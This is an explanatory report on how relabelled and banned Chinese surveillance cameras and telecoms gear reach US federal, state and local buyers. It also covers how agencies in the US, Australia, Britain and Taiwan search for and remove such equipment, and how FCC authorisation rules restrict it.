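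The Army team had done roughly what the rules required. It saw that neither Amcrest nor Global Data Center was on the list of banned companies, and it relied on the seller's declaration. Global Data Center said it had trusted the product information from the brand, "as is industry standard". Amcrest freely told The Intercept that its products did not comply with the ban, so anyone in the chain could have found out by asking.

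The Air Force's purchase of Lorex cameras in May 2020 was a more basic failure. Dahua had bought Lorex in 2018, so checking who owned the brand would have caught it. Lorex objected to the word "rebranding" and said it specified and designed its own products, which other companies manufactured. IPVM found that the model the Air Force bought was identical to a Dahua camera, down to the placement of the screws.

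Another case came to light by accident when Grinta, a security company in Venezuela, emailed IPVM, apparently mistaking it for a dealer. Grinta had a State Department contract worth $31,238.80 to supply cameras in Caracas, and it urgently needed Interlogix cameras for the US embassy. According to IPVM's *Banned Hidden Relabelled Hikvision Surveillance Purchased By US Embassy* (2021), the publication replied that Hikvision made those models and that selling them to the government was illegal. Grinta's representative answered that, to his knowledge, the brand had nothing to do with Hikvision, and that the client would surely not request an illegal one. Interlogix was not on the list of prohibited manufacturers, and the State Department would say only that it regularly reviewed that list.

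Grinta almost certainly did not know. Someone hiding a banned product would hardly ask a publication known for exposing Hikvision relabelling to supply it.

### Who gains from not asking

A reseller that asks who built a camera may lose the sale, and it can make its declaration in good faith without asking because it is allowed to rely on what it already knows. Brands can leave compliance to their dealers. Honeywell told The Intercept that the dealers were responsible for meeting agencies' requirements, and that it notified them when it learned of a problem listing.

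Government buyers also have little reason to check closely. The 2016 auditors found that GSA judged its contracting staff mainly on the speed and number of awards they processed. Agencies placing orders care about price, sometimes more than the law allows. In December 2025, according to Centre Law Group's *Trade Agreements Act and Buy America Act Compliance Update*, a federal court ruled that the Department of Veterans Affairs had broken the Trade Agreements Act by choosing a non-compliant supplier over a more expensive compliant one. The act generally bars goods made in China from the schedule, whoever makes them, so a relabelled Chinese camera often violates both the act and the vendor ban.

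### What a false declaration costs

The penalties are heavy on paper. The Justice Department explains that under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the damages plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a seller cannot avoid liability simply by refusing to check. The law also lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

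Schedule sellers do pay for lying about origin. In May 2025, LED Lighting Solutions and its owner agreed to pay $300,000 to settle allegations that they had sold Chinese-made lighting to agencies under false certificates, according to *Connecticut Company and Owner Settle Liability for False Claims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut. They had allegedly arranged for at least one order to ship directly from China to the agency that bought it. When the company joined the schedule, it had given GSA a letter attesting to its supplier's compliance.

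The larger recent settlements concern unpaid import duties. Ceratizit USA, a supplier of tungsten carbide products, agreed in December 2025 to pay $54.4 million to settle several allegations, including that it declared Chinese goods as Taiwanese to avoid tariffs. The whistleblower received about $9.75 million, according to the Justice Department. Redi-Bag USA settled a similar case for $7.3 million in July 2026. PubKGroup's *Tariff Enforcement at the Forefront* reported a $549.5 million settlement by another importer, the largest ever in a trade case under the act.

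No public settlement appears to be based on a false Section 889 declaration, more than seven years after Part A took effect, probably partly because the sums are small. Before penalties, if the full value of Grinta's contract had counted as damages, tripling it would give about $94,000, and a whistleblower with the same share as in the Ceratizit case would receive about $17,000. The government would also have to show that the seller knew, or recklessly ignored, who made the cameras, which is hard when the seller had only the brand's claim to go on. Christian Nagel, a government-contracts lawyer, told The Intercept that the original manufacturer could be liable too if it should have known that a reseller planned to sell relabelled equipment to the government. Aventura's executives went to court for fraud because their emails showed what they knew, but most resellers would have no such emails.

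### What GSA has changed

Sonny Hashmi, then GSA's commissioner for purchasing, accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations in 2023 and said, in a response quoted by MeriTalk, that GSA had "proactively resolved all of the issues identified in the report". But GSA cleared three of the four price lists and cancelled the fourth contract only after the auditors pointed them out. The inspector general has since closed the recommendations on removal delays and on refunds to agencies, which means that GSA took the corrective steps it had promised, but not that anyone has tested the catalogue for relabelled equipment.

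From fiscal 2026, all schedule sellers must report each sale to GSA. In principle, GSA could use these reports to trace the buyers of a banned item, which it could not do in 2023. But the inspector general objected that GSA had never made the reporting system work in nearly a decade of trials, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s newly expanded acquisition data reporting program is riddled with ‘shortcomings’*. The reports also contain the same unreliable part numbers as the catalogue.

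An executive order of March 2026 requires GSA to verify "Made in America" claims on all its buying platforms, according to a letter from the agency that August (GSA, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the order did not make clear how much review it required. By the summer, GSA and the Small Business Administration had removed 22 product offerings over false claims of American origin, according to Covington (2026), another law firm.

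That action began with a competitor's complaint rather than a filter. The SBA (2026) reported that Sherrill Manufacturing, a New York flatware maker, had told officials that China-based companies were selling partly foreign goods as American. A rival manufacturer knows the products and loses money to false listings, so it can spot them and has a motive to report them that GSA's reviewers lack. Camera makers could also report false listings, but the order covers only claims of American origin, so it would not require GSA to check a reseller's claim that a relabelled Dahua camera was made in Taiwan.

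## Why do state and local governments keep buying equipment that federal agencies may not?

State and local governments keep buying this equipment mainly because it is cheap and, in most places, legal for them to buy. Section 889 binds federal agencies and the firms that sell to them. A school district spending its own money can openly order a Hikvision-branded camera.

### What the Georgetown study counted

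*Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, gives the fullest count of these purchases. The researchers searched GovSpend, a commercial database of public purchasing records, for the names of the five companies in Section 889 and found 10,028 lines. They checked these by hand, removed accessories such as camera mounts and phone cases, along with anything outside 2015 to 2021, and grouped the rest into 5,680 purchase orders.

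At least 1,681 state and local bodies had placed those orders, in every state except Vermont, and had spent about $45.2 million. Public schools, colleges and universities placed three-quarters of the orders. Most buyers were small, and about half appear in the data only once. But one mid-sized public university in Michigan spent about $15.1 million on Huawei network equipment and support, a third of the national total. Two school districts in Arkansas each spent over $1 million on Hikvision systems.

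Most of these purchases were lawful, and about 60 percent of the orders date from 2015 to 2018, before Part A of the federal ban took effect in August 2019. The 1,258 orders from 2020 and 2021 are a better measure of how far local practice diverged from the federal rule. Orders peaked at 1,139 in 2018 and fell by almost half by 2020. Some buyers probably heeded the federal warnings, but the pandemic also disrupted school spending in 2020, and the data do not show how much each contributed to the drop.

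The total is a minimum, because GovSpend does not cover every public body and scrapes its records from documents with no standard format. Corrigan and colleagues suspect that bodies with more security expertise publish less about their equipment, which would exaggerate the schools' share. They also searched only for the five companies' own names, so, like GSA's catalogue filter, they would have missed relabelled cameras, along with any invoice that lists only "dome camera, outdoor". If some buyers switched from Hikvision's own brand to a relabelled one after 2018, the records would show a false drop in purchases.

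### Why the purchases continue

The main federal limit on these buyers is Section 889's grant provision, and the FCC has a similar rule for its own subsidies. Both are easy to work around because a district can spend its grant on permitted laptops and pay for Hikvision cameras out of local taxes.

State rules often cover only the state's own offices. In Colorado, public bodies spent $202,000 on the five companies' products over seven years, according to Axios' *Colorado state and local governments buying banned Chinese tech*. The governor's technology office said it barred its contractors from using goods or services from the federally banned companies. But the office spoke for only part of the state government and had no role in local communities' purchases.

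Price is the next reason. Corrigan and colleagues report that a basic Hikvision dome camera costs about $90, and that similar models from Canadian, Japanese and South Korean makers cost more than double that. For a district buying 500 cameras, the difference is over $45,000 before installation. The researchers argue that school purchasing officials tend to have less security expertise than other buyers and so are more likely to choose based on price. That is plausible, but the purchase records cannot prove it.

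Small buyers also save effort by using cooperative contracts, in which one public body runs the competition and others order from the resulting contract. A town that buys this way relies on whatever checks the first body made. In the Georgetown data, the vast majority of orders went to distributors and very few to manufacturers, but the data do not show how many orders came through cooperative contracts.

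Few state and local buyers have staff who could trace a product to its manufacturer. An Army team and a State Department contractor both failed to recognise relabelled cameras, and a school district with a small IT office is unlikely to do better. These buyers also get little help from federal agencies. In *Telecommunications* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that GSA and the Defense Department don't broadly share what they know about the five companies' affiliates, even with other federal agencies. Corrigan and colleagues had called in 2022 for a public master list that towns and schools could check.

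Many public bodies also don't know what equipment they own. Audits of school systems suggest how weak record-keeping can be, although they were not about manufacturers. New York's state comptroller found that New York City's schools, which have nearly 900,000 students, had no clear understanding of the data they collected or the risks they faced, according to Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026). Arlington's public schools in Virginia spent about $7.1 million on devices in one school year, and ARLnow's *Audit raises red flags about oversight and security of tech equipment* (2025) reported an auditor's concerns about how the district looked after them. Districts with gaps like these are unlikely to have a list of who made their cameras.

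### Five state bans and their loopholes

By October 2022, Corrigan and colleagues could find only five states that restricted such purchases on national security grounds.

| State | Measure | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Directive, 2019 | State agencies buying products of the five companies or Kaspersky | No money for replacements |
| Louisiana | Laws, 2020 and 2021 | State agencies and publicly funded schools buying what Section 889 covers | Only as broad as Section 889 |
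| Texas | Law, 2021 | Critical-infrastructure contracts with companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Resellers can supply the same equipment |
| Georgia | Law, 2022 | State bids by companies "owned or operated" by the Chinese government | Resellers again, and no list of companies |
| Florida | Executive order, 2022 | State agencies buying or using technology that is banned federally | Addressed to state agencies, so counties and schools fall outside it |

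The Texas and Georgia laws restrict who can sell the equipment. Under the Texas law, Hikvision could not win a contract to put cameras in a water treatment plant, but a local dealer could win it and install Hikvision cameras. Because public bodies buy nearly all of this equipment from dealers, a rule about the seller's nationality stops very few purchases. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that a ban "must target the product, not the seller".

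Georgia's law also leaves unclear whether "owned or operated" covers only China's state-owned enterprises or a much longer list of companies. Bidders must certify that the Chinese government does not own them, and lying carries a fine of at least $250,000, but an American dealer that sells Dahua recorders can sign truthfully. In July 2022 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, nevertheless published a model policy based on the Georgia law.

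Vermont, Louisiana and Florida restrict the product itself, which in principle closes the dealer loophole. Corrigan and colleagues rightly prefer this approach. But Section 889 also restricts the product and still lets relabelled cameras through, and a Louisiana school has less help than a federal agency in spotting them.

Florida's order had the widest scope of the five. It follows federal bans automatically and tells agencies to avoid technology from seven countries "as much as feasibly possible". The researchers worried that its loose standard of evidence might let officials ban a product based on one security firm's claims.

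Vermont's directive went furthest on equipment already in place, requiring agencies to review their systems and begin phasing out banned products within 90 days. Vermont was also the only state with no recorded purchases, but the directive probably doesn't explain that. It applied to state agencies, while schools do most of the buying in other states, and Alaska, North Dakota and Wyoming recorded only one order each without a ban.

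### What has changed since 2022

More states have acted since the study, and Texas, New York and Florida have taken different approaches. Texas now names manufacturers in its prohibited list. The version that Texas Southmost College (2026) posted, last updated in February 2026, has 17 hardware makers, including all five Section 889 companies, the camera maker Uniview, the router maker TP-Link and the drone maker DJI. It also covers "any subsidiary or affiliate". A companion list covers software, including that of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

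The list clearly improves on the 2021 law, although it omits an unaffiliated brand that relabels Dahua cameras. The list grew out of a governor's directive, and the law the legislature passed afterwards covers apps on government devices, according to the Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology*. The hardware ban therefore seems to bind state agencies and universities more firmly than school districts.

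New York's law is the most important of the three for local buyers because it applies to them directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to QNS's *Hochul signs new-age 'cyber-safety' law sponsored by AM Rajkumar*. Its local-government provision, *Restriction on purchasing certain technology which poses a security threat* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids towns, counties and other political subdivisions to buy technology that Section 889 bars from federal procurement or that is on a list the state's technology office will keep. Because the provision uses the federal definition, it covers relabelled cameras but leaves the same doubts about what "produced" means.

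A New York town can get a waiver if it cannot find a compliant product at US market prices or at a price that isn't "prohibitively expensive", provided that the waiver serves its interest and would not endanger a state network. The provision requires no audit and includes no money for replacements. Nobody has to remove existing equipment, and buyers may keep using it for its whole life. The provision takes effect on 19 December 2027, more than nine years after Congress passed Section 889.

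Florida nearly closed the dealer loophole for its counties. An early version of a 2026 bill would have stopped government bodies from knowingly buying information technology "through a third-party seller" if a company tied to a country of concern had designed, manufactured or assembled it, according to an analysis on the Florida Senate website. Vendors would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they were not such companies. In *Florida Targets Foreign Government Influence in Politics, Contracts, and Infrastructure* (2026), the Florida Association of Counties told members to expect costs from reviewing vendors and changing their contracting procedures.

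The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/HB 905* (2026) shows that the legislature passed the bill without the technology clause. The final text tightens the definitions in an existing ban on camera systems from vendors in countries of concern, but that ban still depends on who the vendor is. Even the dropped clause would have applied only to buyers who knew where the equipment came from, and the affidavit was another self-certification.

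Some state attorneys general have acted against sellers instead of waiting for purchasing rules. In August 2026, the distributor ADI and its parent company, Resideo, agreed with Nebraska's attorney general to stop in-state sales of products made by Dahua or Hikvision (Vail, 2026, *Resideo, ADI Agree to End Nebraska Sales of Certain Chinese-Made Surveillance Products*). Because the agreement is defined by manufacturer, it should also cover relabelled models, and a distributor usually knows its suppliers. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation of Lorex under data privacy law in October 2025 over components from Dahua (Law360, 2025, *State AGs May Extend Their Reach To Nat'l Security Concerns*).

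Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reports that Hikvision has confirmed it will stop supplying cameras to the American market, after years of tightening FCC restrictions and federal procurement bans. The withdrawal should reduce new purchases by schools more than any of the state laws, since it takes away the cheap product, but it doesn't affect the cameras schools have already installed.

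Nobody knows how much of this equipment state and local governments have. No state auditor appears to have published a search for banned equipment between 2024 and 2026, but GAO has at least asked six federal agencies what is connected to their networks.

### The case for leaving the cameras up

A town can defend keeping its Hikvision cameras because replacing them would take money from the same budget as teachers and roads, and federal help is scarce. The FCC's replacement programme was for small telecoms carriers that had Huawei and ZTE equipment, and first-round applicants asked for $5.6 billion when Congress had provided about $1.9 billion. When the Georgetown study came out, the programme did not cover Hikvision or Dahua cameras.

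Many sites are also not very sensitive. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge this, contrasting power stations with university quads, and say that replacing every untrusted device in the country is not feasible. They also concede that officials rarely publish details of specific breaches, so a school board has little evidence of the risk to weigh against a quote for new cameras.

They reply that any connected device, even a cheap one, can give an attacker a way into the rest of a network. They note that Chinese state-sponsored hackers breached at least six state governments between May 2021 and February 2022, but they cite this as evidence that hackers want to get into state networks and do not attribute the breaches to Chinese equipment. Elsewhere they acknowledge that ordinary breaches are often easier than attacks through a deliberately planted backdoor. For a typical school, then, installing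 security updates and keeping cameras on a separate network would probably reduce the risk more per dollar than changing the brand.

The argument is much weaker near sensitive places. The study cites an FBI investigation which found that Huawei equipment near military bases could capture or disrupt communications about the US nuclear arsenal. A small town next to a missile field may matter more than a big city's school system, so a rule that treats all public buyers alike will spend too much on the schools and too little on the town.

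New York bans new purchases and lets old equipment wear out, which is a reasonable compromise on cost. The law would work better if it also required towns to list the equipment they have, because without an inventory no one can tell which cameras are near something important or when the last of them is gone.

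## What do agencies find when they search for banned equipment they already own?

Federal agencies that search for banned equipment now report finding almost none. Much of it is probably gone, since cameras wear out and agencies are barred from buying new ones from the five banned companies. But the latest searches covered only equipment sold under those companies' own names. In 2019, the Defense Department's total rose about fivefold when it also counted affiliates and relabelled brands.

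Both results appear in a May 2026 GAO report on six departments that have intelligence arms: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. GAO collected the results of searches the departments had run since 2019, then asked each department to run a new search. Each did so on a single day between September and December 2025.

### Four ways to search

| Method | Who used it | What it can find | What it misses |
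|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory: a search of the department's own list of IT hardware | All six | Equipment that somebody recorded, with its maker and location | Equipment that nobody recorded, or recorded under the wrong maker |
| Network scan: software that detects active devices | All six | Devices connected at the time | Stand-alone cameras, some classified networks, phones that connect now and then |
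| Purchase records | Homeland Security, Justice, Treasury | Equipment of any kind, connected or not | Where the equipment is now |
| Physical inspection | Defense | Any camera that staff can see | Whatever the label and casing hide |

Federal security standards require an asset inventory to name each device's manufacturer, but a clerk who unpacks a relabelled camera is likely to enter the brand on the box, as sellers do in GSA's catalogue. Purchase records have the same weakness, so a search of either can miss banned equipment.

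Most of the departments said their scans covered between 76 and 100 percent of their network equipment. A scan's coverage depends on where the department has placed its sensors, and it cannot detect a camera that records to a local recorder that isn't on the network. Physical inspection can find that camera, but it is slow and takes a lot of staff. In the Defense Department's search, facilities and logistics workers mostly checked the cameras and recorders by eye.

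Five of the six departments also use tools that check devices as they try to connect. Treasury, for example, requires its bureaus to detect unauthorised devices, isolate them and cut off their access.

### The Defense Department's two counts

| | 2019 inventory | December 2025 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Video surveillance only | Any covered device on the network |
| Where | Facilities of 17 of the 46 components | The perimeter of the department's network |
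| Names | The five companies, their affiliates, and several brands that had disclosed covered products | The five companies |
| Networked devices found | More than 300 from the five companies, about 1,500 in all | 3 |
| Stand-alone devices found | More than 1,000 from the five companies | Outside the scan |

The figure of 1,500 may include some equipment that the ban does not cover, because the department told its components to count all video equipment from brands that had disclosed at least one covered product. For a brand like Honeywell, the count would include lawful cameras as well as relabelled ones.

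The inventory also missed some buildings. Nearly all the components that did not take part were tenants of one that did, or relied on one for security. Officials estimated that the 17 participating components were responsible for more than 75 percent of the places likely to have such cameras. If the remaining places had cameras at the same rate, the total would be closer to 2,000.

Even if half of the additional 1,200 devices were lawful, a search for the five names alone would have missed two-thirds of the covered equipment. GAO still asked the departments in 2025 to search only for the five names, because it knew of no authoritative public list of affiliates.

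The December 2025 scan is good evidence that very few devices from the five companies remain at the edge of the Defense Department's network. Officials said they had confirmed that the three devices were blocked from external access, and that the department was removing them. Multiplying three by five, the 2019 ratio, gives only 15. But the ratio has probably risen, because agencies have searched for the five names since 2019 and those searches would have missed relabelled cameras.

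The scan is much weaker evidence about the rest of the department. The department's network has 45 areas, each with a commander or director responsible for security. The department's Cyber Defense Command can review the areas' scan results, and it has found covered equipment this way, such as routers on Army and Navy networks. No scan detects stand-alone cameras, and in 2019 the five companies' stand-alone cameras outnumbered their networked ones by about three to one.

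An outside count from 2019 was also higher than the official one. Biometric Update's *Thousands of cameras from banned companies operating in U.S. facilities*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the security company Forescout had detected more than 2,700 cameras from banned companies at military installations and other government sites. Forescout could not see every network, so the true number was probably higher. The other five departments in GAO's study reported few or no such devices. Most of the cameras Forescout detected were therefore either on military networks that the inventory missed or at agencies GAO did not examine, unless Forescout recognised relabelled cameras that the departments could not.

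### What the other departments found

Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury told GAO that they had found no covered equipment connected to their networks since 2019. Energy had found and removed some in 2019, and its scan in December 2025 flagged one possible device, which officials thought might be an error. Homeland Security did find software from the listed companies and removed it. Treasury still had analogue cameras at one facility, not connected to its network, and was buying replacements.

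The Justice Department deliberately uses covered phones in countries where no other equipment works with the local networks. It has waivers from the Director of National Intelligence to buy them. The department bars agents from connecting these phones to its network and tells agents to avoid discussing sensitive operations on them.

### Three obstacles to a better search

Officials told GAO that they often lack information about a product's supply chain. The State Department said that equipment it bought from resellers before Section 889 might include covered parts, because resellers then had no duty to disclose them. Homeland Security said that manufacturers were reluctant to share what they regard as proprietary information. The problem is largest at the Defense Department, which relies on more than 200,000 suppliers. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) found that the department had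 learned little about the vast majority of these suppliers despite its efforts to trace them.

Rebranding also makes banned equipment harder to find. Treasury learned from the Aventura investigation that its buildings contained cameras covered by the ban. GAO says Aventura colluded with a "covered entity" to sell to Treasury. At least one of the suppliers that prosecutors did not name was therefore one of the five companies or an affiliate.

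Officials also lacked a reliable list of the five companies' affiliates. GSA has the longest known list, with about 700 names, up from just over 400 at the time of its inspector general's audit. According to *The Compliance System That Runs on Trust* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post about GAO's September report, GSA built the list with commercial tools that map supply chains. When the Air Force tested such tools, it found them only 60 to 70 percent accurate. They flagged suppliers that posed no risk and missed others that did.

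Any such list goes out of date because companies change their names and buy and sell one another. A list from 2017 would not include Lorex, which Dahua bought the following year. A current list would leave out an affiliate that its parent had sold, even though cameras it made before the sale might still be installed. To search for old equipment, an agency needs to know who owned each brand when it made the camera. Even a complete list of affiliates would omit independent relabellers, so the Defense Department added some of them in 2019.

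The Defense Department told GAO that it no longer keeps a list of affiliates because corporate structures change too quickly. That is a weak reason, because the imperfect list it used for its 2019 inventory helped it find several times as much equipment as the five names alone.

GSA and the Defense Department shared information on affiliates with each other only occasionally until GAO began asking about it, and both said the law did not require them to share it. In September 2026, GAO made four recommendations that the two agencies share what they know, and all four remained open. Both agencies agreed, but the Defense Department promised only to assess whether collecting the information was feasible.

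### Searches in Australia and Britain

When Australia's Defence Department searched its buildings, it found far more Chinese-made equipment than it had reported. It had told Senator James Paterson, who was asking federal agencies about Chinese-made cameras, that it had one device. In November and December 2022 it identified 41 systems at 17 sites. The defence minister ordered a full physical audit in February 2023, which found 435 devices (Basford Canales, 2023, *Defence finds 435 Chinese cameras*).

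The count rose from 41 to 435 partly because the first figure counted systems and the second counted devices, and one system can contain several devices. But Celia Perkins, a deputy secretary of the department, said the audit had also found many more devices than the department had registered. Staff had looked in places they might not have checked before, including daycare centres, homes and shops.

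The department removed what it could at once, but some cameras needed specialist equipment to reach, and others had to stay on for reasons such as workplace safety. Perkins expected all of them to be gone by 30 June 2023. Across the whole government, agencies had reported at least 913 Hikvision and Dahua devices at 250 sites to Senator Paterson, according to an article he republished (Paterson, 2023). By June the count had passed 1,000. Whinnett (2023) reported in *Purge grows on China-linked CCTV devices* that every department had decided to audit and remove its devices.

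In November 2022 the British government told departments to stop installing surveillance equipment at sensitive sites if its maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, according to *Security Update on Surveillance Equipment* (2023) from NPSA, the government's protective-security agency. This definition covers Chinese manufacturers in general, so officials do not have to keep a list of five companies and their affiliates, but they still have to find out who made a relabelled camera.

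Removal took longer in Britain than in Australia. In 2024 the foreign ministry (FCDO) wrote that the vast majority of sensitive sites had never used the equipment and that over half of the rest had replaced it. The government aimed to finish by April 2025. In November 2025 the security minister told Parliament that removal was complete at all the sensitive sites "originally identified" (Jarvis 2025, *China-manufactured Surveillance Equipment*). The statement doesn't give the number of sites or cameras, so people outside government can't judge how thorough the search was.

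### Taiwan's count of Chinese brands

Taiwan carried out a much broader count after its cabinet, the Executive Yuan, banned Chinese-made electronics from government use in December 2020. In January 2021 agencies had to report what they owned. The reporting instructions, Taichung City Government's *行政院資安管考系統「重新盤點大陸廠牌資通訊設備」填寫注意事項*, listed seven brands, including Hikvision, Dahua, Huawei and the drone maker DJI, with a space for others. Agencies decided what counted, but they had to include Chinese brands wherever the product was made. By May 2021 the total was 19,256 devices at 2,596 agencies and schools, including 4,556 drones and security cameras, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

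Agencies had until the end of 2021 to replace the devices. Guidance from the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, counted a product as replaced once an agency stopped using it officially, even if it was still on the books (*盤點及汰換大陸廠牌資通訊產品相關注意事項*). On 1 January 2022, an unnamed official told the Taipei Times that agencies had reported replacing nearly all of the devices, apart from a few approved exceptions. But that October the digital ministry was monitoring 6,496 products, according to Chuang and Wu's *MODA places over six thousand Chinese products under monitoring*.

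Part of the difference probably comes from a change in definition. The January 2021 instructions told agencies to leave out Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, while the October 2022 figure included it. By June 2026, the Taiwanese university YunTech listed Lenovo as a banned brand (YunTech, 2026). A laptop an agency already owned could therefore be acceptable in the first count and banned later.

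Taiwan's counts include hardware that never connects to a network, which American scans miss, but they have two large exceptions. The cabinet's guidance generally leaves out companies with Chinese capital that are based in Taiwan or a third country, some of which would probably count as affiliates under Section 889. Taichung City Government's *大陸廠牌資通訊產品及委外經營公眾場域盤點原則* (2025) also generally leaves out hardware that agencies bought through shared government supply contracts, presumably on the assumption that somebody has already checked those products. That assumption failed in GSA's catalogue.

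Counting equipment by brand also misses foreign products sold under local names. In July 2026 a legislator said that Taiwan's police, coast guard and customs service were using fingerprint and face-recognition terminals that a Taiwanese company was suspected of relabelling. Hioe (2026) reports that the certification data matched products from a subsidiary of the Chinese company ZKTeco, and that the manual contained terms used in China but not in Taiwan. The supplier had won 16 tenders over about a decade.

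The army had a similar problem with dashboard cameras. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found that military vehicles had used them for about three years before a legislator's question led the defence ministry to discover suspected Chinese parts. Hioe puts the number of cameras removed at 800.

### Removing old equipment or letting it wear out

None of these three governments appears to have published what its removals cost, so it is hard to compare them with the American approach, which mostly lets banned equipment wear out. A Defense Department official told GAO that the stand-alone cameras from 2019 were probably gone, because the department usually replaces cameras when the warranty expires and outdoor ones last about five years on average. Section 889 also stops the department from renewing contracts to repair them.

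Waiting for banned cameras to wear out costs nothing extra, and for ordinary outdoor cameras it may be almost as fast as ordering their removal. Britain took up to three years to clear its sensitive sites. A camera that was already two years old when a removal order began might have worn out by the time a crew came to remove it.

But five years is only an average, and indoor cameras can last much longer. Treasury's analogue cameras were still in place more than six years after Part A took effect. In August 2025 Defense Department officials did not know whether the stand-alone cameras were still in use, so it is a reasonable but unverified guess that they are gone.

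Waiting also treats all sites alike, although a camera in a command centre matters more than one in a car park. The Defense Department had already rated networked cameras in secure spaces as high risk and stand-alone cameras in public spaces as moderate, with other combinations in between. Over 40 percent of the 300 or so networked devices from the five companies, or at least 120, were in the highest category. Replacing them would have been a small job for a department of that size. Officials discussed what to do from March to May 2021, could not agree, and took no further action at the time.

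An order to remove equipment gives officials a reason to look for it properly. Australia's Defence Department had been taking down Chinese-made cameras since 2018, but it did not know how many it had until the minister demanded a full audit.

A cheaper option is to leave a device in place and control what it can reach. The Defense Department's Comply-to-Connect programme requires components to identify everything on their networks and check that it meets security standards, such as having up-to-date malware protection. The deadline for full operation was 30 September 2026. Because these checks do not rely on the manufacturer's name, they could stop an insecure relabelled camera that a search for "Dahua" would miss. A relabelled camera that met the standards would still pass, and one that never connects to the network would not be checked.

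## Does it work better to stop banned products before they reach the market?

Controlling which products may enter the market works better than controlling public buyers, at least against equipment that openly carries a banned company's name. A sales ban binds every importer and shop, so it doesn't depend on thousands of school districts following a federal purchasing rule. It is much less effective against relabelled equipment, because the officials who approve products also rely on what the applicant tells them.

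The main American example is equipment authorisation, the FCC's system for approving devices that emit radio energy, which include most modern electronics. Nobody may import, sell, ship or use such a device unless it complies with the FCC's rules. The system exists to prevent radio interference, and until 2022 who made a device did not affect its approval.

### How a device gets approved

A company that wants to sell a wireless camera first sends a sample to a laboratory, which measures its radio emissions. The company then files the results with a certification body, a private organisation that reviews applications for the FCC. An approved device gets an FCC ID, a code that must appear on the device or its screen. Anyone can look up the code in a public database.

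Many products without a radio transmitter, such as wired cameras, can take an easier route called a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, in which the seller vouches for the product. There is no central database of these declarations.

In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving anything on its Covered List, a register of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC can add companies to the list only on the basis of a finding by Congress, the Commerce Department or a national-security body. It had listed the five Section 889 companies in March 2021. Applicants must now declare that their product is not covered, state whether they are on the list themselves, and name a US agent who can receive legal papers. Listed companies may not use the supplier's declaration of conformity.

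The FCC's ban covered all new telecoms and video equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but for Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera it covered only the uses named in Section 889, such as guarding government buildings. The FCC cannot tell from a camera where it will be used, so it refused all new models from these three companies until each had an approved plan for keeping its products out of the banned uses. By June 2026 it had not approved any of their plans, so the partial ban had blocked all their new models.

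### What the court upheld and sent back

Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 rules but won only a small part of the case. They argued that their cameras were not "communications equipment" and should never have been on the list. In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that it no longer mattered whether the cameras had belonged on the list. Congress had ratified the list in 2021 by ordering the FCC to stop approving listed equipment, knowing that the two companies were on it.

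The companies won their argument about the ban's scope. The FCC had defined critical infrastructure as anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy, including food and agriculture, or to 55 national functions such as supplying water. The companies said this could include coffee shops, used-car lots and dry cleaners. The FCC did not rebut the point, and at the hearing it could not name any infrastructure that its definition left out. The court struck out the definition and told the FCC to write a better one, but left the ban in force.

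That took more than two years. Within weeks of the ruling, Hikvision filed a plan that included its own list of ten kinds of critical asset. By February 2025 it was asking the court to make the FCC process its applications, according to Communications Daily's *Hikvision Asks D.C. Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests* (2025).

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) introduced the new definition in July. It keeps the sectors and functions but drops "connected to", and it covers only assets so vital that losing them would debilitate the country. Hikvision had objected that the FCC's draft made "little or no practical difference", and the FCC narrowed the wording before adopting it. Hikvision's frustration is understandable, because it won its point about scope but still could not sell a new model for any use.

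### Models approved before the ban

The 2022 rules applied only to new approvals, so a Hikvision camera approved in 2021 stayed legal to import and sell. *The true cost of cheap surveillance*, an article in the conservative American outlet Blaze News, found Hikvision-branded cameras for sale on Amazon from about $50 after the ban.

The rules may have made the cameras on sale less secure, since they kept out newer models. Blaze News cites tests done for the broadcaster Radio Liberty in which experts broke into an older Hikvision camera within 15 minutes, while a 2023 Hikvision model did best.

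The FCC did not deal with older approvals until June 2026. Its notice, *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026), bars the import and marketing of listed equipment approved before the 2022 rules. People who already own it may keep using it.

For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the new ban applies only to the named uses. A distributor may still sell an old Hikvision model to a restaurant but not to a police station. Distributors often sell cameras to installers without knowing where they will be used, so this distinction will be hard to enforce.

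### Banned parts inside other companies' products

Manufacturers often buy a ready-made radio unit, called a modular transmitter, that already has its own FCC approval. Until late 2025, another firm's device could lawfully contain a unit from a listed company. The FCC (2025) called this the "modular transmitter loophole" and voted in October to close it, with effect from 26 December (Federal Register, 2025). Hikvision has challenged that order in court too. The FCC replied that the company lacks standing to sue, Dreid (2026) reported in *Hikvision Lacks Standing In FCC Fight, DC Circ. Told*.

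In July 2026 the FCC extended the rule to "logic-bearing" hardware, which roughly means any chip or board that processes digital signals. The extension doesn't cover screws, housings, plain batteries or software. It took effect on 13 October. Nine days later the FCC blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. They were the first products it had stopped under the extended rule, according to *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026).

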